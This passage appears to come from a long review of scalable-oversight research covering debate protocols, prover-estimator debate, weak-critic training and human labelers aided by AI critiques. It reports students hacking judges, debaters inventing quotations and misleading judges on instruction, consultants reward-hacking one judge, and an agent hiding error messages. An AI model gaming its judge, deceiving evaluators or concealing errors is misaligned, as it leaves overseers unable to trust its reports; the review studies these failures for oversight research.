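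The researchers also tried two methods without a critic. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. This should be harder to exploit because the judge may see a correct solution alongside the wrong one, but the student hacked this judge even faster than in the baseline. In the second, Alice had to write short numbered steps. Alice's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, possibly because the format interfered with the mathematics.

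### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve a problem alone. The student hacked this judge sooner. Debate slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the student came close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

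The debates were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, accused Alice of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals, and Alice answered in the same style. The rebuttal still seemed to draw the judge's attention back to the mathematics. In one case, Bob told the judge to examine a derivative closely without saying what was wrong with it. Alice replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

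In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give a convincing wrong answer. Alice complied at first, though it sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training with the standard judge then raised Alice's accuracy to about the same peak as with normal instructions, with or without Bob, though the judge's verdicts again stayed more accurate with Bob. With the weakened judge, Alice's accuracy peaked at about the usual level even when the researchers told Bob to mislead the judge too. But Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts were worse.

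Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers call this a mild test because the misbehavior came from a prompt rather than earlier training. A model that had learned to deceive during training might not stop as readily.

### Training debaters on assigned answers

Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters in 2024, but they assigned them the answers to defend, on questions about short stories. The experiment therefore tests whether training makes debates more useful to a judge, not whether it makes the student more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, was the stronger model, but it could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

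On each of the trained side's turns, the model wrote two speeches and the debate continued from each. The judge's confidence at the end showed which speech had worked better, and the model learned to prefer speeches of that kind. The fully trained debaters beat their untrained versions in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a statistically significant change (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

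Debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story after training as before. Consultants quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, its ratings correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

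Most of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides, and the rebuttals apparently added little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with one consultant. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, one for each answer, who had not seen each other's case. Debates also worked as well without a second turn. The mathematics experiment had only one proposed answer, so any help from Bob had to come from what it wrote about Alice's solution.

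### Obfuscated arguments

When an argument is obfuscated, a critic may know that it contains a flaw but be unable to find the flaw and expose it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors can be so hard that common encryption relies on the difficulty.

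Suppose Alice claims such a number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob knows this, but neither he nor Alice can tell which one it is. Bob has to guess which range to dispute, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and so on. After six rounds, Bob ends up at the false claim in one debate out of a million. In all the others, the last claim is true and the judge sides with Alice.

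Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation also arose naturally in earlier experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020. The mistakes in the DeepMind transcripts were much simpler, such as overlooking when a letter arrives, so the mathematics experiment does not show whether Bob could cope with obfuscation. Training on a judge's verdicts rewards any wrong solution that the critic cannot refute, so a more capable Alice might well discover obfuscated arguments.

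### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into parts. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true, and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
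3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination. If these estimates imply a different probability for the main claim, and Alice named the right direction, Alice gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If Alice named the wrong direction, Alice loses.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's estimate for it.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

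For example, Bob thinks a claim is 90% likely and Alice says this is too high. Alice then names two subclaims that must both be true for the claim to hold, and Bob puts the probability that both are true at 60%. Alice's expected gain is 0.3, multiplied by a weight that grows each round. This growth ensures that an honest Alice has a net gain once Bob contradicts itself or the human's verdict, however much Alice lost in earlier rounds.

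With the large number, Bob wins by being honest about what it doesn't know. Bob can say from the start that the number is almost certainly not prime. It then estimates that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all are equally likely, so each of Alice's claims is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, and Alice can't profit from them without knowing where the factor is. If a human could check a range directly and Alice said that 90% was too low, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero.

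Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum payoff against any Bob, if its argument meets the conditions below. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob can hold Alice's average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions Alice answers correctly. An Alice that is right half the time would then earn at most about half the minimum. If Bob is good enough, developers could therefore tell from Alice's payoff whether training had worked, without knowing any correct answers. The guarantee concerns averages, so the judge may still be wrong on individual questions.

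The first condition for an honest Alice is that it can give the correct answer to every subclaim it might have to defend. The second is that its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

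Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If an argument has ten steps that must all be true, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the argument fails, so ρ is 10.

Training needs far fewer debates when ρ is low. The number needed before the rewards separate honest from dishonest answers grows like ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. Over six rounds, that is about 4,000 debates for the drug claim and a million for the ten-step argument, which is no better than guessing which step to dispute. Mathematical proofs are usually like the ten-step argument, so the problems in the DeepMind experiment would probably be a poor fit for this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software verify mathematical subclaims and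 using debate for less exact ones. The protocol rejects a true claim if Alice has only an unstable argument for it, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

The result about Bob does not depend on stability, but the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and for ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion. The proof also uses the correct answers to construct Bob, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find one. In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem's original definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities where the proof requires the overall probability of each subclaim.

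Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no experiments, and their proofs rely on the human's verdict in the last round being correct. They leave open how to handle systematic errors in human judgment or debaters that hide information in their choice of subclaims.

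## Using the weak model as a critic instead of a labeler

In the training experiments so far, the weak model's labels or verdicts decided what the student learned. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the weak model a smaller role. The strong model answers a question, the weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. Jin and colleagues argue that a useful comment is easier to give than a correct label. A weak model that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution skips a case, and the strong model can then use its own knowledge to fix the solution.

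In this experiment, the weak model helps the strong one, so the first two links of the chain, which concern help for the supervisor, are not tested. The experiment only partly tests the third link, whether better supervision produces a better student, because Jin and colleagues did not train a student on the weak model's labels for comparison. They also did not test the step to harder questions.

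### Revising an answer after a weak critique

Jin and colleagues first tried the method without any training. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, and AIME is a high-school mathematics contest. The table gives the percentage of items the strong model got right. When the model has sixteen attempts, an item counts as solved if any final answer is correct.

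| Test | Critic / strong model | One attempt, alone | One attempt, with critique | Sixteen attempts, alone | Sixteen attempts, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) / Phi-4 (14B) | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | Phi-4-mini (3.8B) / Phi-4 (14B) | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B / Qwen3-8B | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |

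With one attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. The GPQA Diamond gain is about three questions out of 198, and the AIME gain is two problems out of 60. It would be notable if a critic that solved only 40% of the AIME problems itself could reliably help a model that solves 72%, but a gain of two problems is too small to show this.

The GPQA result for sixteen attempts is hard to interpret. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of comparisons like this because a model can raise its score by varying its guesses. With four options, random guessing would answer 99% of the questions correctly at least once in sixteen attempts. Phi-4 scored lower than that because it often repeats the same wrong answer, so a critique that only made its answers more varied would raise the score. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises a similar concern about mathematics problems with few plausible answers.

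On IFEval, two attempts with critiques solved 79.71% of the items, a larger share than sixteen attempts without critiques, so the gain can't come just from drawing more answers.

### Best, random and worst critiques

To test whether critique quality matters, Jin and colleagues took one critique per question and reused it for all of the strong model's initial answers to that question. The "best" critique came from an attempt in which a wrong answer became right, and the "worst" from one in which a right answer became wrong. Many questions may have had no such attempt, in which case they had to use another critique. These are the results for sixteen attempts.

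| Critique | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 77.82 |
| Worst, reused | 83.33 | 87.99 |
| Random, reused | 87.37 | 88.54 |
| Best, reused | 92.42 | 90.94 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.40 | 90.76 |

On GPQA, the strong model answered one fewer question correctly with the worst critiques than with no critique. On IFEval, it scored 10 points higher even with the worst critiques than with none. This may be because few IFEval items had a harmful critique to select. The result also suggests that part of the gain comes from a second attempt, in which the model can reread the instructions and fix what it missed, regardless of the critique's content.

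Jin and colleagues also conclude that a good critique can help with answers other than the one it was written for, because the "best" critiques did better than separate ones. The comparison can't support this, because a question already counts as solved with separate critiques if any of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. The additional questions solved with "best" critiques are therefore ones for which no critique met the definition of "best," so the difference must come from chance or from the substitute critiques.

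The results for one attempt are also puzzling. With only one critique to choose from, the best, random and worst critiques are the same, yet the IFEval scores were 73.81%, 71.29% and 68.29%. Either the scores vary a lot between runs or the selection involved something the description leaves out.

### A second attempt without a critique

Jin and colleagues compared a baseline model that answered once per attempt with a model that had a critic and revised its answer. They did not test revision without a critique, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the critique and how much from the chance to revise.

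Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, ran this comparison on other tasks. One model wrote an answer, a second criticized it and a third revised it. On all five tasks, revision with a critique from a model of only 0.6 billion parameters produced better final answers than revision without a critique. The average gain was about 10 points in scheduling meetings, 8 in logic puzzles and 5 in summarizing news. These averages include runs in which a small model wrote or revised the answers, so they don't only measure how a weak critic helps a strong model.

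A larger critic added little, but the size of the reviser mattered a great deal, and a reviser that was too small could make the answers worse. One schedule had two mistakes. It gave one person a 60-minute meeting when 75 minutes were needed, and it put another person's meeting before she was available. The 0.6-billion-parameter critic found only the first mistake, while a 32-billion-parameter critic found both. Finding one real mistake may often be enough if the reviser can repair the rest.

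These results make it more likely that the critiques also helped in Jin and colleagues' experiment. But critiques do not always help. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation, one round of critique and revision lowered average quality from 83.46 to 82.13. Translations from German to Chinese improved by 3.29 points, while those from English to Spanish lost 5.01. When a translation is already good, revision has few errors to fix and can easily introduce new ones.

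The critic's training can also matter. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewarded critics when their critiques led to better revisions. These critics improved a 70-billion-parameter model's answers more than revision without a critique did, while critics trained by another method did worse than no critique. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter critic also helped a 72-billion-parameter model, though less than it helped smaller ones.

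### On-policy critique distillation

A model that needs a critic for every answer is slow and expensive to use. Jin and colleagues therefore developed on-policy critique distillation, which trains the strong model to answer as if it had read a critique. "On-policy" means the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
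2. The weak model writes a critique of each answer, and the strong model uses it to revise the answer.
3. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.
4. For each critique that passes, the strong model goes through its original answer twice, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As the teacher, it sees the critique. As the student, it does not. At each point, both predict the next token.
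5. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's.

The updated model then writes new answers, and the weak model critiques them, because a better model makes different mistakes that the old critiques would not cover. Critiques that passed the filter in earlier rounds stay in the training set.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, the loss, is

L(θ) = (1/|S|) × Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ,f₎ Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

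Here *S* is the set of examples that passed the filter, each with a question *x*, an original answer *y* and a critique *f*. The model's weights are θ, and π gives its probabilities for the next token, given the question and the part of the answer before position *t*. The only difference between the two sides is that the teacher's side includes *f*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

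KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

It is zero when they are identical. The teacher's side stays fixed during each update, so the student moves toward the teacher.

For example, suppose that partway through a solution, the student gives "therefore" an 80% chance of coming next and "but" a 20% chance. The teacher, which has read that the solution overlooks a case, gives each word 50%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If training moves the student to 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. After many such updates, the student should be more likely to consider the missing case without a critic's prompting.

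The student never trains on the weak model's text, so the method doesn't directly teach it to imitate a weaker model. The student doesn't train on the revised answer either, which is used only to test the critique. A misleading critique could still shift the teacher's predictions the wrong way, so the method includes a filter.

Jin and colleagues' contribution is to use a weaker model as the source of feedback; the general technique is older. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) traces it to work from 2022 in which a model made predictions with extra text, then learned to make the same predictions without it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model learns to make its first attempt more like the one it makes after feedback.

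### Results of the training

Jin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on 2,500 instructions with critiques from Phi-4-mini, which they had first trained on another 2,500 examples, and tested Phi-4 on IFEval. For science questions, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 129 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond set, and tested it on another 121. Neither model had a critic during testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight responses per item.

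| Student | IFEval | GPQA, outside Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.60 | 38.22 |
| Best point in training | 68.74 | 42.67 |
| End of training | 68.69 | 39.26 |

On IFEval, the student kept nearly all of a 7-point gain, although its accuracy dipped to 64.83% partway through. On GPQA, its accuracy peaked after six of the ten rounds, and it then lost most of the gain. Jin and colleagues report that peak accuracy, which they could identify only by using the test answers. The student scored above its starting accuracy after every round, by 2.3 points on average, so training probably had some benefit. But the loss, which should have fallen, quadrupled over the ten rounds. Jin and colleagues suggest that critiques are a noisier signal in science, where every step of the reasoning has to be right.

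The experiment's only comparison is with the untrained model. It has no student trained on the weak model's labels, so it can't test the paper's central idea, that a weak model is more useful as a critic than as a labeler. It also lacks a student trained on correct answers, which would provide the strong ceiling needed to calculate PGR. A control with irrelevant critiques would also help. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports from such tests that specific, relevant critiques account for the gains in its own method, but its critic was a much stronger model than the student.

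He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, studied a nearly identical loss on programming problems and found a way to predict the result before training. They gave the teacher different kinds of extra text, such as error messages or another attempt at the problem. The more this text improved the teacher's accuracy at the start, the more the student improved through training. For Qwen3-8B, the student's gain was about 1.5 times the teacher's initial advantage. Jin and colleagues' results loosely fit this pattern, since critiques helped a lot on IFEval and little on GPQA, both with and without training. If the pattern holds for weak critics, developers could find out before training whether a critic is worth using.

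### A filter that needs the correct answers

The method's most serious limit is that its filter needs correct answers. Jin and colleagues judge whether a critique was useful by checking whether the revised answer is correct, but weak supervision is meant for questions whose correct answers nobody can reliably supply. The training therefore still depends on labels, even though they don't come from the weak critic.

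A developer who has the correct answers could also skip the critic and reward the strong model directly for solving the problems, as the Google DeepMind team did to find its strong ceiling. A critic might still help, because a critique can explain what is wrong with an answer, while a reward only records that it is wrong. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) gives some evidence of this. In that paper, a stronger model that learned from a weaker model's revisions averaged 65.55%, compared with 63.75% with ordinary rewards, but the critiques used to make those revisions also drew on the correct answers.

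The filter also does not check whether the original answer was wrong. If the strong model is right both before and after a useless critique, the critique passes the first test, and only the check for relevance and usefulness can exclude it.

The weak model could instead judge the revised answers, perhaps with a critic's help, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. But the filter would then keep critiques that lead to wrong answers the weak model accepts, reintroducing the errors of weak labels. A program can check answers for some tasks, including many of IFEval's instructions, but those tasks have the least need for a weak supervisor. Jin and colleagues list better ways of estimating critique quality as future work.

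### Rescued and spoiled tasks

A filter matters because critiques can turn right answers into wrong ones. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple formula for the balance. If an agent working alone fails on a share *p* of its tasks, a critic rescues a share *r* of those failures, and it spoils a share *d* of the successes, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

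In a pilot test on household tasks in a simulated environment, an agent failed 89% of the time on its own. Adding the critic turned about 12% of those failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures. The formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points because the agent had so few successes to lose. Even an accurate warning can do harm if it disrupts the agent's work. On easier question-answering tasks, a critic that was very good at predicting failure lowered another agent's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%.

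*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines both effects in coding agents, which edit and test software over many steps. In the Opera system, a critic reads the agent's work at intervals, or after events such as a repeated error or a claim to have finished. If the critic finds a problem, it writes a note that says what is wrong, what to do and how to tell when the problem is solved. The note stays open until the evidence shows that the problem is solved.

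In one case, an agent ran eight searches that found nothing because its search tool did not support one of the options it used. It had also hidden the error messages that would have shown the problem. Without needing to know the solution, the critic suggested a different search command, which found the right file at once. The agent then solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without a critic.

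Stronger agents were more likely than weaker ones to use the critic's notes to solve tasks they had never solved alone, but they were also more likely to start failing tasks they had always solved. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether or not it is right. Weaker agents still generally gained more overall, because they had more failures to fix. In a made-up example, a weak agent fails on 70% of tasks. With the critic, it solves 20% of those but fails on 3% of the tasks it used to solve, for a gain of about 13 percentage points. A strong agent fails on 25% of tasks. With the critic, it solves 40% of those but fails on 8% of the tasks it used to solve, for a gain of only 4 points.

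Opera's filter, unlike Jin and colleagues', does not use the correct answers. Before a note reaches the agent, a second call to the critic model checks whether the visible evidence supports it and whether the correction is necessary. Another check decides when a note can be closed. With both checks, the critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 8.9 points on DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks. Without them, the gains were 2.6 and 4.5 points, respectively.

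This suggests that developers can screen out some bad critiques without labels, but it is not evidence that a weak critic could do the screening. Opera's usual critic was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model more capable than the agents, and no test used a critic weaker than the agent. The closest tests had agents critique themselves. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE this way, so a critic does not have to know more than the agent. On the two benchmarks where the smaller Qwen3.5-9B could solve any tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own critiques but at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Software tasks also give a critic error messages and test results to use, which science questions do not.

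Mei and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on runs in which it had succeeded with help from a critic, the larger Qwen3.8-27B. They removed the notes and rewrote the diagnoses as the student's own reasoning. On software projects outside the training set, the student's success rate without a critic rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training on the larger model's own runs worked about as well there (39.5%), but it cut the student's score on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%, whereas training on the student's runs left that score at 25.8%. A student may therefore lose less of its existing ability when it learns from corrections to its own work than when it imitates another model. But Mei and colleagues, too, kept only runs that had solved the task, so the training again depended on a reliable check of the final result.

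## Human labelers who read AI critiques and debates

The weak supervisors in the training experiments were small models standing in for people. Researchers have also studied people, by giving them AI critiques of summaries and programs or by having them judge debates. These studies test how good the help is and how well people use it. None trained a student model on the assisted labels, so they don't test whether the help improves the student.

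### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one story, the narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking him as "Minecraft Steve." The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention a video game.

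In the main experiment, labelers wrote down every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. A third of the summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had deliberately hidden, so the researchers knew of a flaw that labelers should find in each of these.

Labelers found the flaw hidden in a misleading summary 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without, in about the same amount of time. The average number of valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, against 73% without help, which suggests that the labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model proposed.

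The critiques also lowered labelers' average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and labelers found fault with 78% of those summaries, up from 54% without critiques. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but summaries have no answer key to confirm this. Saunders and colleagues had first tried having labelers compare answers, which is how developers usually collect preferences for RLHF, but found that task harder to work with. They left training a model on the assisted ratings as a next step.

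Saunders and colleagues also asked whether critics keep up as models improve. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize. Labelers found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries flawless, but over 30% of the strongest models'. But larger models were also better critics, and their skill at critiquing grew faster than the difficulty of critiquing their summaries. When a summary had a flaw, a larger model was more likely to write a helpful critique of its own work. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it fundamental. Their models had learned only by imitating people, and the trend might not hold with reinforcement learning.

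A critic may also detect a flaw without being able to explain it. To measure this, the researchers chose the better of two summaries from a model, using either the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed or people's judgment of how severe the flaw described in its critique was. The model's estimates led to better choices, by about the same margin for small and large models, so the gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it did not shrink with size. On addition and a reading test, the critiques did better than the estimates. Where the gap exists, it limits how much self-critique can help, because a labeler sees only what the critic writes.

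### Critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from critiques of summaries to critiques of programs written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write the critiques.

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
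2. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bug to look for.
3. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the critic trained to raise its predicted rating.

One program was supposed to open only files inside the directory "/safedir." It checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another directory whose name began the same way would also pass.

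Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on inserted bugs, and in 63% on bugs that ChatGPT had produced. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. The 63% figure is the better guide for labeling, since labelers have to find the mistakes a model makes naturally.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's. Their reviews contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors. They mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was probably to remove some of the false alarms.

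A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and raises more false alarms. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + weight × number of passages criticized

A higher weight favors longer critiques. The researchers do not know which weight is best for training, because finding out would require collecting a separate set of RLHF data at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

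Whether a thorough critic leads to better labels than a cautious one depends on how well labelers recognize false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. The cautious critic finds 10 of the bugs and raises false alarms about 4 sound programs. The thorough critic finds 16 bugs but raises false alarms about 24 sound programs. If labelers reject every program the critic faults and approve the rest, the cautious critic leaves 14 wrong labels and the thorough one 28. If labelers recognize three-quarters of the false alarms, the cautious critic leaves 11 wrong labels and the thorough one 10.

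McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated "flawless," most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the response with the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer thought the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second labelers gave "flawless" responses a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, since people reviewed only the responses it had faulted, and some reviewers may have accepted problems the critic invented. Still, the critic seems to have found many errors already in the training data.

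McAleese and colleagues did not train a new ChatGPT on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but warned that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

### Human judges and human debaters

In a debate, the labeler hears from someone who can dispute a false alarm. In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, a difference that is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The 19 participants, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began about four months after the debates and the set of participants had changed.

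Before hearing any argument, judges recorded how likely they thought each answer was. They updated this after every round and decided when to stop. Their score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who stopped immediately with 50% on each answer would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with debate but −1.24 with consultancy. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of the consultancy score. Without it, consultancy judges would still average slightly below −1, even though they usually picked the right answer, because they were too confident when they were wrong. This overconfidence matters for pipelines that use a labeler's confidence, as in Radhakrishnan's proposal to train only on confident comparisons. Even with debate, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

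Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest that more skilled debaters and better-trained judges could raise accuracy further, but they acknowledge that more skill would also help the dishonest side.

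When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer and 74% of those where it defended the correct one. Debate may have shown no advantage because there was little deception to expose, and a more persuasive model could give a different result.

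Michael and colleagues proposed training an AI judge on human decisions and then training debaters against that judge, but they did not train a model on the verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later trained debaters against an AI judge and improved the judge's accuracy, but no person judged the debates used for training.

### Labelers who expect the AI to be right

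The stories in the debate study were fictional, and nearly all judges began with no opinion about the answer. But a labeler at an AI company may well know the model's answer and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put people in this position in *Confirmation bias*, named for the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes.

Participants chose between two answers to questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers told them the AI was usually but not always correct. It was right on 75% of the questions, while participants' first guesses in the first study were right on 55%.

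That study had 192 participants from the recruitment site Prolific, who each got four questions. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and then gave new probabilities. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer.

After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, less than they would have scored by copying the model's answers. Accuracy was 73% for those who had read both arguments and 69% for those who had not. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, but they did make participants more cautious. With a typical change of opinion, someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would move to about 83% after a conversation alone, and to about 74% after also reading both arguments.

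Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong (*p* < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replication. They found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right. But the arguments made participants' stated probabilities less accurate overall, probably because they reduced trust in a model that was usually correct.

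Each participant had one question on which GPT-3.5 was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model happened to support the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant put the answer together from several replies, got the model to contradict itself, or did both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

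People in the second study had more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, stated a probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and stated a final probability. About half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a sentence about crying at a funeral, one suggestion was to look up the two Lojban verbs that distinguished the proposed translations. A separate group of ten people did web research without any AI help.

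| Source of the label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person with GPT-4's answer and argument | 74% |
| The same, plus GPT-4's research questions | 73% |
| Person with web research only | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer, copied | 75% |

The two best people in the group without AI help scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. That group had only ten people, too few to show that seeing the answers kept the others from scoring higher, but some non-experts could evidently do much better than the model. Experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may be why the questions didn't help.

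After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true in a second wave of the study, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. An argument for a wrong answer can contain many true statements. For example, a legal argument might cite a real statute and state the general rule correctly, but overlook an exception. A reader who checks the statute and the rule will find them correct and trust the conclusion more.

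This explanation is plausible, but the study does not rule out others. An unbiased reader who happened to check only the true claims would also become more confident. A larger study in which participants did their research before seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate the two explanations.

The results also cast doubt on an earlier success. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. That advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

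Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach a model good research habits by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 72 research records from the two best participants. The fine-tuned model's answers were no more accurate than those GPT-4o gave when asked directly. The model was trained on how people checked answers rather than on their labels, so this result does not show how training on assisted labels would have affected it.

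### Models trained on human approval

GPT-4's errors in that study were ordinary mistakes. Training on human approval could produce more convincing errors, because it rewards any wrong answer that people accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models.

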